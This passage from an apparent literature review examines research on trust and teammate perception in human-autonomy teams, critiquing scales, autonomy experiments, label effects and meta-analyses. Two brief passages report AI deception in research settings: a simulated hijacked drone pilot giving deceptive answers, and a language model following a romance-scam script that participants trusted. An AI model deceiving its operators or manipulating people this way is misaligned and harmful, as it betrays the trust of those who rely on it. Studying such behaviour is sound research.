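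In *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023) studied a different aspect of working with a machine, the bond that makes team members want to stay together and keep working together. They started with 134 statements, mostly from scales for human teams. In an online study with low-cohesion and high-cohesion scenarios, statements about morale, leadership and how well teammates complement one another did particularly well. However, some excellent statements belonged to scales that seemed to have problems. The researchers did not expect group pride, a traditional part of cohesion, to matter much in teams with machines, especially as autonomy becomes more common.

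Ratings of a machine can also depend on the opponent it faces. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School took part in live dogfights in which a human pilot followed an agent's directions. The perceived appropriateness of the agent's behavior varied with the difficulty of the opponent. Six people are too few to validate a scale, but the result suggests that designers should not compare scores from easy and difficult missions as if they depended only on the machine.

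### Do trust questionnaires measure trust?

A researcher testing the AAT model has to measure trust as well as teammate-likeness. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has seven questions about trust and five about distrust. The standard scoring method reverses the answers about distrust and adds them to the rest, which treats distrust as the absence of trust.

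Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, question this method. They pooled 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army studies and found two related factors, one for each kind of question. If they are right, two people with the same total score could have different attitudes. One might have no strong feelings about a machine, while the other trusts its aim but deeply distrusts its targeting data.

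The evidence for separate factors is weaker than Wright and colleagues suggest. In the kind of test they used, a statistically significant result normally means that the model does not fit the data well, but they describe theirs as a sign that the two-factor model does. The distrust questions are also the first five on the form and are all negative, so people may answer them alike because of their wording or position. However, Wright and colleagues also discarded forms on which people gave mostly the same answer to both kinds of question, treating them as contradictory. Some of those people may have felt both trust and distrust, so removing them could have made the two factors look less distinct than they are.

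To see whether separate scores for trust and distrust were more informative, Wright and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which 20 people worked with an aid that classified people as possible threats. The combined trust score was significantly lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the aid's reasoning than when the aid filled them in from what it had inferred. The separate scores showed this difference less clearly, since average trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50, which narrowly missed significance, and distrust did not change significantly.

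Wright and colleagues also emphasize that the difference between trust and distrust scores varied significantly across the study's four conditions. But that difference is nearly the same as the old combined score, which rises with trust and falls with distrust, so the result adds little to the case for two scores. They found that perceived reliability was significantly related to trust in all four conditions, but to distrust in only one. With 20 people, a correlation has to be above about .44 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with distrust.

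Questionnaires written for human teams or ordinary automation may also miss what is distinctive about human-autonomy teams, a concern that *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses. Because a single questionnaire cannot capture changes in trust, Bhatti (2021) examined a behavioral measure instead, based on how teammates send one another information without being asked. Researchers can record this behavior continuously, but its meaning is ambiguous. A navigator may volunteer information because she trusts the machine to use it well, or because she doubts that the machine would request it.

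For safety, designers need to know whether trust is calibrated. They can't learn this from a rating of 4 out of 5, because it has no units they can compare with the machine's accuracy. They could instead ask analysts how many of the next 100 night pictures they expect the photo-identification aid to get right. The aid is right on 60% of night pictures, so analysts who say 75 are overestimating it by 15 pictures.

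## Experiments that change how the machine behaves

A questionnaire can show whether people who see a machine as a teammate also tend to trust it. Designers also need to know how changing the machine affects teammate-likeness and trust. Several research groups have varied an agent's behavior, or how much of it people see, and measured teammate-likeness or trust. (Other experiments keep the behavior the same and change only the label, calling the agent a tool for some people and a teammate for others.) Most of these groups did not plan their work around the AAT model, so matching what they changed to its six dimensions takes some interpretation.

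### Giving the machine more autonomy

Agentic capability is the easiest of the six to manipulate, because a researcher can let the machine do more without asking. Müller and colleagues compared an agent with no, partial and high autonomy. All 94 participants went through all three conditions, and the researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting data. They measured perceived interdependence, the sense that each partner has a role of its own, whether the agent seemed more like a team member or a tool, and identification with the team.

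All four ratings were higher with partial autonomy than with no autonomy, but they did not differ between partial and high autonomy. This is a plateau rather than the inverted U that Müller and colleagues describe, which would require the ratings to fall at high autonomy.

The result supports the model's link between agency and teammate-likeness at low levels of agency but not at high ones. Perceived interdependence did not go down, so the plateau is probably not due to highly autonomous agents leaving people little to contribute, with lower interdependence cancelling out higher agency. It seems more likely that people need to see some agency before they will regard a machine as a teammate, and that beyond this point more of it makes little difference. That would fit the view of Lyons and colleagues that agency is a necessary characteristic of a teammate. The participants' own explanations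 also support this interpretation, since from partial autonomy onward, collaboration and human-like cues mattered more to them than extra autonomy.

A small effect at the top of the range is still possible. With 94 people, an experiment of this kind has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations and would usually miss a change of 0.1.

Those outcomes are all perceptions of the team. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) varied autonomy and measured trust. Each participant worked with four simulated drones, which flew themselves over desert settlements and photographed soldiers. Someone then had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. After five minutes, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy.

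Every participant flew four missions, one at each level of autonomy. In the manual condition the drones found targets but left the labeling to the person. In the advice condition they suggested a label. In the consent condition they filled in the label and the person had to confirm or change it. In the veto condition they labeled the targets and filed them as solved, and the person could go back and make changes. The table shows the averages.

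| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Wrong routes, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People performed better, felt less stressed and found the workload lighter in the two more autonomous conditions, but they did not trust the drones significantly more. Excluding stable differences between people, the level of autonomy accounted for 21% of the variation in stress, 13% in performance and 12% in workload, but only about 3% in trust.

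The experiment was a weak test of the idea that agency produces trust, so this result is only weak evidence against it. With 41 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if that difference was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. Rebensky and colleagues had also removed six people whose trust ratings or signs of distrust were unusually far from the average. This was risky because some of them may have been the people who reacted most strongly to the drones.

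Rebensky and colleagues suspect that the drones still felt like tools to participants rather than teammates. Average ratings of how far the team coordinated its activities ranged only from 3.21 to 3.38 on a four-point scale across the four conditions, and 10 to 20% of the answers in each condition were missing. If they are right, the extra autonomy did not make the drones seem like teammates, which is the first step in the AAT model, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether teammate-likeness leads to trust.

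The manipulation of agency also slightly changed how the drones communicated. Messages described what a drone "thinks" the target is in the advice condition, and what it had "marked" in the consent condition. Rebensky and colleagues think the tentative "thinks" may have led people to question the advice.

In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues had 50 people share a simulated workspace with an AI agent. Some versions of the agent had a fixed level of autonomy, while another adjusted its autonomy to the situation. Teams did best with the adaptive agent, and people rated it the most intelligent. Designers may therefore need to consider when a machine should act alone, as well as how much autonomy makes it seem like a teammate.

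### When trust stays the same and checking does not

The missions of Rebensky and colleagues also show why the level of trust can be an uninformative measure. In every mission, the drones missed two of 26 targets and, wherever they gave labels, mislabeled two of the 24 they found. Because they were equally reliable in the advice, consent and veto conditions, a well-calibrated person should have trusted them about equally in all three. A flat trust rating is therefore desirable for safety, even though it does not support the AAT model.

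As autonomy increased, more participants left the drones' labeling errors uncorrected. This was most common in the veto condition, where participants also found the fewest missed targets. Yet most said this condition helped them scan and monitor the drones because it gave them more time.

Without help, drones that find 24 of 26 targets and label 22 of those correctly score 84.6%. If the performance scores are shares of the same 26 targets, the average of 88.5% in the veto condition is about 23 targets, so the person recovered roughly one of the four that the drones missed or mislabeled. The average of 85.0% in the advice condition is about 22 targets, no better than accepting every suggestion. People caught more of the drones' mistakes in that condition, so they presumably lost targets elsewhere, perhaps by running out of time to classify them all.

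Rebensky and colleagues interpret the missed errors as complacency and suggest that people in the veto condition trusted the drones too much. This is plausible, but the interface could also explain why they missed errors. In the consent condition, every target stayed in an urgent list until the person dealt with it, whereas in the veto condition targets went straight to the solved list and people had to look for them there to check them. Lee and See noted that the effort involved may lead people to rely on automation or ignore it, regardless of how much they trust it. Participants' stated trust barely changed, which fits the effort explanation at least as well as the overtrust one.

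The researchers also counted how often participants took their own photographs, as a measure of distrust. Participants took the most in the advice condition, followed by the consent condition. On its own, the effect of autonomy on these photographs was statistically significant and accounted for 6.7% of the variation. However, the result is tentative because the overall test of stated trust and photographs together narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06).

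Whether the photographs show distrust is also debatable. The drones missed two targets in every mission, and Rebensky and colleagues had told participants to expect errors about one time in ten, so even a participant with perfectly calibrated trust would have taken some photographs. In the manual condition, participants may have been too busy to take any, even if they distrusted the drones.

Rebensky and colleagues recommend the consent condition for this kind of mission. The evidence for it comes mostly from accuracy, workload and corrected errors. The convoy routes add little evidence because the counts are so small. Even the largest gap, four wrong routes against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight. The trust ratings gave no reason to prefer any of the four designs.

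### Cues and conversation

Other researchers have changed how a machine communicates. Güliz Tokadlı and Michael Dorneich developed a cognitive assistant, an AI system to help astronauts on missions beyond low Earth orbit. Communication delays would keep the crew from coordinating closely with controllers on Earth, so they would have to depend more on autonomous systems. In their 2022 experiment, a system that gave cues about its actions within the work environment seemed more like a teammate than one that worked separately on a screen, according to Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Capiola and colleagues in which changing an agent's behavior affected how people perceived it.

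The 2022 result is good evidence that behavior affects teammate-likeness, the start of the AAT chain, but the responsible dimension is less clear. Cues about a machine's actions make its communication richer. They also help a person anticipate what it will do, which should strengthen the sense of a synchronized mental model. And a machine that acts in the same space as the crew may seem more present than one on a screen, whatever it communicates. A designer who can make only one of these changes can't tell from the experiment which to choose.

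In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (2023), Tokadlı and Dorneich combined their work on space missions with a study of airliners flown by a single pilot and a review of recent experiments. They concluded that people preferred an autonomous teammate with human-like characteristics, including conversation, social skills and gestures that serve as cues. They used such preferences to propose requirements for future aircraft and spacecraft, but said the requirements still needed verification.

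Pilots in the single-pilot study said that a human-like appearance would make them more willing to accept the system, but would also raise their expectations of what it could do. Tokadlı and Dorneich warn that trust and use will decline over time if the machine fails to meet those expectations. They also cite a survey in which people judged robots' suitability for particular jobs more by appearance than by capabilities. In a cockpit, overestimating the system could be dangerous until the pilot discovers its limits.

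In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 31 people played a simplified air-traffic control game over repeated trials with an artificial partner. They trusted a human-like version of the partner more than a machine-like one. This is causal evidence that human-likeness can affect trust even in a very simple task, but human-likeness is not one of the six AAT dimensions.

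In *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as...*, Wynne and Justin Bonny showed people simulated conversations between an AI and a user of a smartphone app, set in several contexts. People were more likely to rate the AI as a human-like teammate after more exposure to the conversations, and also if they had a less negative attitude toward robots and a greater general propensity to trust.

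Of the three predictors, exposure has the result closest to a causal one, because the researchers controlled what people saw. Participants already had their attitudes and propensity to trust before the study. Those results fit the model's claim that a person's characteristics shape perceptions of the machine, but something else could explain them. For example, someone who already uses AI at work may both like robots and find it natural to treat one as a partner.

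The study also shows only a correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust. People who saw the AI as more human-like tended to see it as more trustworthy, useful and acceptable. Bonny and Wynne suggest that encouraging people to see the AI as human-like, through experience with conversation, could improve the results of human-autonomy teams. The correlation is compatible with that, but people could also have described the AI in human terms because they found it useful, or a generally favorable impression could have raised all the ratings.

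People may come to see an AI as more of a teammate as they read more of its conversations, which is awkward for designers because the reading does not make the AI more capable. Schmutz and colleagues reported that people tend to lose trust in AI teammates as they work with them. The two findings are compatible, because people who only read an AI's conversations with others are not affected by its mistakes.

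### What happens when the machine fails

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examined trust in a machine that made mistakes. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets, with two participants on each team acting as navigator and photographer. The pilot was supposedly an AI, but an experimenter in another room flew the aircraft and answered text messages from a script, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The script let the researchers produce the same failures for every team.

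The teams flew one routine mission and then four degraded ones. Some failures in the degraded missions affected the equipment, such as a loss of flight data or a gradual loss of power to the screens. Others affected the AI, which at times stopped responding properly to messages. In one simulated hijacking, the aircraft moved to an enemy waypoint while the AI gave deceptive answers. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and last missions. The researchers also counted instances of anticipatory pushing, their term for volunteering information to a teammate.

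Bhatti and colleagues report in their summary that under degraded conditions, trust and anticipatory pushing increased between the two humans and decreased between the humans and the AI. Their detailed results partly conflict with this. Navigators volunteered more information to the AI in the degraded missions than in the routine one, and the increase for photographers narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06). Navigators also trusted photographers significantly less in the degraded missions, which contradicts the claim that trust between the humans rose. The detailed results do not contradict the reported fall in trust toward the AI.

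The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Bhatti and colleagues justified their comparisons with an interaction that accounted for 19% of the variation left after removing other effects. But their analysis treated trust ratings and message counts as two versions of one measurement. The 19% therefore reflects how the pattern differed between the two measures, as well as between pairs of teammates and missions. It does not measure how far trust in the AI fell.

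The increase in messages to the AI is a problem for anticipatory pushing as a measure of trust, because the measure would be misleading if people volunteer more information to a machine while trusting it less. The researchers sensibly suggest that the humans were taking more control of a pilot that was behaving abnormally, and add that people may have come to see it more as automation than as a teammate. That change would be an example of the feedback loop in the AAT model, but the experiment did not include a rating of teammate-likeness to confirm it.

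Their definition of trust, the expectation that teammates will share needed information with one another, adds to the problem because it builds the proposed measure into what it is supposed to measure. The AI's script also never had it volunteer anything, even in the routine mission, so the study could not test whether a machine earns trust by anticipating what people need. That is the question a designer would most want answered, and studying it would also have directly tested the synchronized mental model.

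The researchers manipulated failure but did not isolate its effects. The routine mission always came first in a session of about seven hours, so the later ratings also reflect practice, fatigue and shared experience. The AI was always the pilot, so any difference between human and machine teammates could partly be a difference between roles. Combining the six types of failure also makes it impossible to tell whether people blamed the AI for faults in the screens. A comparison group with a human pilot, and another that flew five routine missions, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

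### Which of the six dimensions have causal evidence?

A dimension has causal evidence if researchers changed it, held the others constant and saw a change in teammate perception or trust. By that standard, there is little causal evidence. The table covers the experiments of Müller, Tokadlı and Dorneich, Rebensky, Bonny and Wynne, and Bhatti.

| Dimension | How researchers varied it | Effect on teammate perception | Effect on trust |
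|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic capability | By changing the level of autonomy | Rises from none to partial, then levels off | None detected |
| Benevolent intent | Not varied separately | Unknown | Unknown |
| Task interdependence | Only as a by-product of autonomy | Rises along with autonomy, so not separable | Unknown |
| Relationship-building | Not varied | Unknown | Unknown |
| Richness of communication | Through cues, and through exposure to conversation | Rises, but other causes are possible | Correlation only |
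| Synchronized mental model | Through the same cues | Rises, but other causes are possible | Unknown |

Other studies fill a few of the gaps left by these five. In a 1996 experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon, interdependence did make people feel like a team, but the researchers changed the instructions, not the computer. Talk of self-sacrifice makes a robot seem more benevolent, but this finding does not show that people trust it more.

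Relationship-building has the least support. In one experiment in *SOCIAL INTERACTIONS WITH AUTONOMOUS AGENTS*, people set goals and clarified roles with an autonomous partner before starting work. These are standard team-building exercises, but they are about the task, so even a large benefit would not be evidence for task-independent relationship-building.

The evidence that teammate-likeness affects trust is weaker than the evidence that a machine's behavior affects teammate-likeness. Müller and colleagues and the 2022 cue experiment show that a machine's behavior can make it seem more like a teammate. Rebensky and colleagues and Bhatti and colleagues examined trust but did not measure teammate-likeness, so they could not show whether any of the effect on trust came through it. Bonny and Wynne linked teammate-likeness to trust only by correlation. None of the five studies traced the effect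 of a deliberate change in the machine through teammate-likeness to trust.

The neglect may partly reflect how the field sees its own theories. Five years after the AAT model was published, Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that human-agent teaming did not yet have theories like those that explain and predict the results of human teams. Researchers who do not regard the model as an established theory have little reason to organize their experiments around its six dimensions.

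A direct test would be practical. If each of the six dimensions is a feature that a machine either has or lacks, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible machines, but a standard design can estimate a separate effect for each feature from eight carefully chosen combinations, provided that the features do not change one another's effects. That assumption is doubtful here, since friendly conversation may do nothing for a machine that shows no agency. A design with sixteen combinations would keep interactions between pairs of features from distorting the six estimates. People could rate each machine's teammate-likeness and then decide whether to rely on it in a task where its mistakes have consequences for them.

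### Calibration remains unmeasured

None of the five studies measured whether trust matched what the machine could do. In Bhatti and colleagues' experiment, people's trust in the AI appeared to fall when the AI got worse, which is the right direction. But without an estimate of how much trust should have fallen, we can't tell whether people overreacted or underreacted. Some teams had received calibration training before their missions, but Bhatti and colleagues left its effects out of this analysis.

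They also describe an earlier study by Demir and colleagues, in which teams with moderate trust recovered better from failures of the autonomous teammate than teams with less or more trust. This is a correlation, but it goes against any design approach that treats a higher trust score as an improvement.

Rebensky and colleagues had the best data for measuring calibration, since they knew how many errors the drones made and whether people corrected them. They could also have asked participants after each mission to estimate the number of wrong labels, although someone could simply repeat the error rate from the briefing. Changing the number of errors between missions without telling participants would show whether their estimates, and how much they checked, followed the drones' actual performance.

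## Experiments that change what people are told about the partner

Researchers can describe the same partner as a person or an AI, a tool or a teammate, a superior or a subordinate. Under the AAT model, this choice could affect trust even when the partner's behavior stays the same, because a description may change how people perceive the machine.

Someone who knows only that a new colleague is an AI may sensibly rely on past experience with AI systems, so an effect of the label is not always prejudice. The danger is that people will still give the label more weight when they have better evidence about that particular machine.

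### The same colleague as an AI and as a person

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine working in a team of five organizing an author's book tour. The team's data analyst left and a replacement called Dawn arrived. Dawn was described as an AI to 59 participants and as a person to the other 68. The two profiles were otherwise the same, and credited Dawn with accurate predictions, safe handling of data and an award for best data analyst.

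Participants then rated Dawn on scales from 1 to 5. Cognitive trust is confidence in a colleague's competence and reliability. Affective trust is faith in the colleague's good intentions, and it usually grows out of emotional ties.

| Measure | AI | Human | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | −0.45 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 | −0.06 |
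| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 | −0.54 |

The differences in perceived trustworthiness and affective trust were statistically significant. Georganta and Ulfert conclude that people can rationally trust an AI teammate whose competence they take for granted, but that emotional trust is harder to develop. The profile made Dawn's competence plain, so it is not surprising that the label had little effect on cognitive trust. However, the 95% confidence interval for cognitive trust runs from 0.28 points lower for the AI to 0.20 points higher, so a gap as large as the one in perceived trustworthiness is still just possible.

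The lower affective trust may also be accurate. One statement on that scale was about talking freely to team members and knowing that they will want to listen, and people may be right to doubt that data-analysis software wants to listen to them.

Georganta and Ulfert found no difference in trusting behavior either, but this is weak evidence. They measured behavior by asking participants what the imaginary team should do in each of two situations. In one, the options were to let a supervisor hand out the tasks (low trust), let members pick their own (medium) or have the team decide together (high). None of these options requires anyone to depend on Dawn in particular. Total scores averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so at least 70% of the choices were low-trust, which left little room for the label to lower the scores. The scores also had slightly negative correlations with all three trust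 ratings, although a good measure of trusting behavior should correlate positively with them.

### Assigned role and perceived role

The AAT model is about a machine's perceived role, which is what the person working with it takes it to be. This can differ from its assigned role, which is what a designer, employer or experimenter says it is. For example, an employer can call a machine a teammate even if the person working with it doesn't see it as one.

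Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether describing an AI as a teammate leads people to see it as one. About 150 people read a description of a working day in recruiting or research, supported by an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. The teammate version included interdependence and communication, two of the qualities in the AAT definition. Its readers rated the AI 2.68 out of 5 as a teammate, compared with 2.56 among readers of the tool version. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the averages were 30.6 and 27.7. Neither difference was significant, and both groups rated the AI at about 4.5 out of 5 as a tool.

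Participants who saw the AI more as a teammate also reported more team cohesion. The correlation between the two ratings was .80, close to the maximum of about .87 that random error in the scales allows. One scale includes the statement "The AI and I together form a social unit" and the other "I have a good relationship with the AI". Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that both scales may measure the same perception. They also analyzed perceived roles only after finding that the assigned ones had little effect, so the result is exploratory.

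They suggest several reasons why the assigned role failed. The two descriptions may have been too alike, the teammate version left out emotion, and many people may already be convinced that an AI can only be a tool. Wynne and Lyons's stories did shift AAT scores, but they were designed to portray machines as high or low on the model's dimensions. The contrast suggests that people judge a machine's role more by descriptions of its behavior than by the label it is given.

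People can also trust a machine without seeing it as a teammate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a cooperation game in groups with a member labeled human or AI. The group's behavior predicted how much they cooperated, but the label did not. Participants in the AI condition described the AI as trustworthy, fair and part of the team, yet saw it more as a tool than a teammate.

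### Giving the machine a rank

A military organization can give a machine a rank as well as a role. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, the 31 players of the air-traffic control game each had two stars. Their artificial partners had one, two or three stars, and all made the same proportion of errors. The researchers counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting or ignoring one or steering an aircraft by hand as a lack of trust.

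The odds that players accepted a recommendation were 1.56 times as high with a low-ranking partner as with a high-ranking one, although the researchers had expected players to defer to human-like superiors, as soldiers might. The researchers suggest that their Australian participants, who scored low on a scale of deference to authority, disliked taking orders.

Players may not have perceived the ranks at all. After each round they rated their partner from 1 (a follower) to 7 (a leader), and the averages for all six partners fell between 3.75 and 3.95. The researchers suspect that by then players were judging the partner's performance rather than its stars. One player said that trust began with the ranking but "evolved to trust based on the situation". If the researchers are right, the assigned rank would have mattered most at the start.

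Another reason for doubt is that the researchers recorded 3,231 decisions with high-ranking partners and only 2,235 with low-ranking ones, although players spent the same number of rounds with each. If players accepted advice in 18% of the high-rank decisions, the odds ratio implies that they accepted it in about 26% of the low-rank ones, or roughly 580 and 570 acceptances. These figures are approximate because the odds ratio comes from a model with several interactions. They suggest that players took about as much advice from either rank, but more often refused it, ignored it or took over when the partner was high-ranking. Players may have resented a superior, but they may also have been busier in those rounds.

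Counting every acceptance as trust also hides how often players accepted bad advice, the number that matters most for safety. The partners gave some bad recommendations, and a player who accepted them all would have scored as highly trusting. A designer would need separate acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations to judge whether a rank helps.

### Explaining the same warning in two ways

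Experiments can vary what people are told about how a machine reaches its conclusions. In a simulated security patrol, 118 students traveled through a town with a robot that classified each of 24 scenes as safe or threatening. Half received messages citing physical evidence, such as heat readings or a weapon-shaped X-ray image. The others received messages about people's states of mind, such as stress inferred from facial temperature. The researchers expected the physical messages to make the robot seem like an advanced tool and the psychological ones to make it seem more like a human partner.

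The messages slightly changed how students perceived the robot. Students in the second group rated its judgments as more psychological (3.24 out of 5, against 2.81), but average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust depended far more on whether the robot's verdict matched the visible danger, such as broken windows and angry crowds. It was about 4 out of 5 when the verdict matched and about 2.5 when it did not.

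The explanation did affect which students trusted the robot. Before the patrol, they had rated their confidence in robots that make psychological judgments. That confidence correlated with trust at .42 in the group that received psychological messages and at −.10 in the other group. Average trust can therefore stay the same while a new description raises some people's trust and lowers others'. A commander looking only at the average would miss the operators who had become too trusting.

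The students' reliance on visible danger seems sensible, but a chemical sensor is most useful in a street that looks safe, which is where people are inclined to doubt its warnings. Students trusted a warning about a safe-looking scene slightly more when the robot cited physical evidence. Nobody told them whether the robot had been right, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation improved calibration.

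### Reactions to a partner that fails

In these experiments the partner mostly performed well or had no chance to fail. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, summarizes a project on what happens when a human or robot partner breaks trust. The project tested 204 people in person and 953 online over several studies.

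Participants acted as bankers and lent between $1 and $7 a round to a runner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent money back. They believed that the runner was a person or a robot, but the runner's moves were prerecorded. In the third and fourth of five rounds, the runner returned only half of the loan. The reason depended on the condition:

- *Ability:* the runner bumped into buildings and collected too few boxes.
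- *Integrity:* the runner did well but kept most of the money.
- *Benevolence:* the runner went for red boxes, whose earnings it did not have to share.

The banker lost the same proportion of the loan each time, so any difference in trust came from the apparent reason for the loss, not its size. The three conditions correspond to the three parts of perceived trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' theory.

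In the in-person study, ratings of overall trustworthiness fell further for the robot than for the human after failures of ability and benevolence, but not after failures of integrity. The amounts people risked by lending to their partner fell after every kind of failure, with no difference between human and robot partners.

The report's summary oversimplifies when it concludes that people are biased against robot partners. In a later online study the direction reversed, and the human's overall rating fell more than the robot's. This may be because the robot was not physically present online, or because the sums of money were smaller. Alarcon also found that, after a failure, people who think of automation as either perfect or useless judged the robot to be much less benevolent.

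Alarcon recommends that engineers find ways to display a system's benevolence even when it makes a mistake, so that people react less harshly. This could be harmful. If a robot has lost half the money because it can't find its way through a maze, people are right to think less of it, and a reassuring message about its intentions would keep them lending to it.

### Why trusting behavior is similar on average

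*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. In the table, *g* is the difference in standard deviations, and a negative value means a lower score for the artificial partner.

| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
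|---|---|---|
| Behavioral trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Helpful or generous behavior | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

For behavioral trust, the data favored no difference over a difference by about 13 to 1. For stated trust, the ratio was less than 3 to 1, so there may be a small difference. So people think less of artificial partners than human ones and treat them less generously, but rely on both about equally.

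These results are compatible with the lower ratings that Georganta and Ulfert found, partly because a person's opinion of a machine is different from their reliance on it. A person can find a machine cold, doubt that it cares, and still take its advice because the advice is good. Alarcon describes a 2019 study by Xie and colleagues with the same pattern. People worked on simulated drone missions with a partner they believed was either a human or a robot, though both ran the same software. They reported more trust in the "human" but behaved no differently.

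Experience may also wear the label's effect away. Suppose a person expects human analysts to be right 90% of the time and AI analysts 80%, and holds these expectations about as firmly as if they came from *m* observed cases. If the person then watches *n* cases and weighs them all equally, the gap between two analysts with identical records shrinks to

(*m* / (*m* + *n*)) × 10 percentage points.

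With *m* = 10, the gap is 10 points before the first case, 5 after ten cases and 1 after ninety. Georganta and Ulfert measured trust in a partner participants had only read about, before any cases (*n* = 0), when a label should matter most. People may update more slowly than these figures imply, or give extra weight to failures.

An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. The studies of trust varied more than chance would explain, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating their averages as universal. A 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues, which Alarcon describes, suggests that one reason is when trust was measured. People at first trusted a computer's advice more than a human-like agent's, but their trust in the computer fell faster once it became unreliable. Measuring trust early would therefore show a bias toward the computer, while measuring it late might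 show the opposite.

Some of the gaps in opinion also reflect more than the label, because many of the pooled studies let the human and the machine differ in appearance. Where appearances matched, the gap shrank to −0.17 for perceived competence and −0.06 for likeability, and neither was significant. In customer service, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) likewise notes that people react worse to automated agents, but less so than researchers had assumed.

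Labels can still change how people treat the partner. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which people cooperated less with a cooperative bot once they knew it was a bot. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a penalty for the AI label in an experiment that included no artificial agents. This could matter in a human-autonomy team, because an operator who relies on a drone's reports but doesn't bother to send it useful information would score well on behavioral trust and still weaken the team.

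Descriptions of a machine's character may also matter. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI in writing tasks when it was presented as having values. This is the opposite of what a designer would have predicted if they expected such a description to increase trust, and trust to increase reliance.

### Can a story stand in for work with real stakes?

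Georganta and Ulfert used vignettes, short descriptions of situations that participants imagine themselves in, as did Hoffmann and colleagues. Vignettes are inexpensive and let a researcher change one word while keeping everything else the same. But participants have nothing to lose if Dawn's analysis is wrong, so their ratings are closer to predictions about trust than to trust itself.

Zhou and colleagues could compare imagined encounters with real-time ones for only a few responses. People assigned artificial partners much less responsibility than humans in imagined encounters (*g* = −0.63), but the gap was smaller and not significant in real-time ones (−0.19). For qualities such as rapport and empathy, the gap was −0.71 in imagined encounters and disappeared in real-time ones (0.08). People seem to exaggerate their social distance from machines when they only imagine the encounter, so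 the affective gap that Georganta and Ulfert found might shrink once people had worked with Dawn for a few weeks. However, only three real-time studies measured responsibility, and all of them took place in laboratories, while the imagined encounters were online. Zhou and colleagues report no comparably clear difference between imagined and real-time encounters for trust.

Vignettes can also make an effect look too small. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that reading about an AI teammate may not produce the thoughts and feelings that working with one would. Because the errors can go in either direction, a designer can't correct a vignette result by a fixed amount.

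Adding action to the story does not necessarily make the stakes feel real. In the air-traffic control game, some aircraft carried supplies and others carried passengers, but the cargo made no overall difference to how often players accepted advice, although they would presumably care a great deal about real passengers. The lending game made the stakes more real because participants could lose money, though losing a few dollars is still very different from losing an aircraft.

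A vignette can show how a crew might react to an announcement that an AI will join them, or whether a job title raises false expectations. How often the crew will check the machine's work at the end of a long shift depends on workload, habit and the machine's record, so a vignette can't show that.

The experiments that Zhou and colleagues pooled leave out modern generative AI, and most covered a single encounter. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied longer contact with such a system. For seven days, participants exchanged messages with a human and a language model, both following the same instructions from a romance scam. Nobody told participants that one partner was an AI, and they trusted the language model more. When the researchers revealed that one of the two was a machine, 20 of 22 participants identified it correctly. The clues had been available all week, but they had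 not kept participants from trusting the language model before the disclosure.

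## IMPACTS: seven attributes used to design a military decision aid

*IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) gives designers a list of seven characteristics that an autonomous system must show to gain and keep its human partner's trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Hou and Ho worked for Canada's defense research agency, and Dunwoody for the Royal Canadian Air Force. They report that the list guided the design of software that helps drone crews determine whether they may fire a weapon.

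### What the seven attributes require

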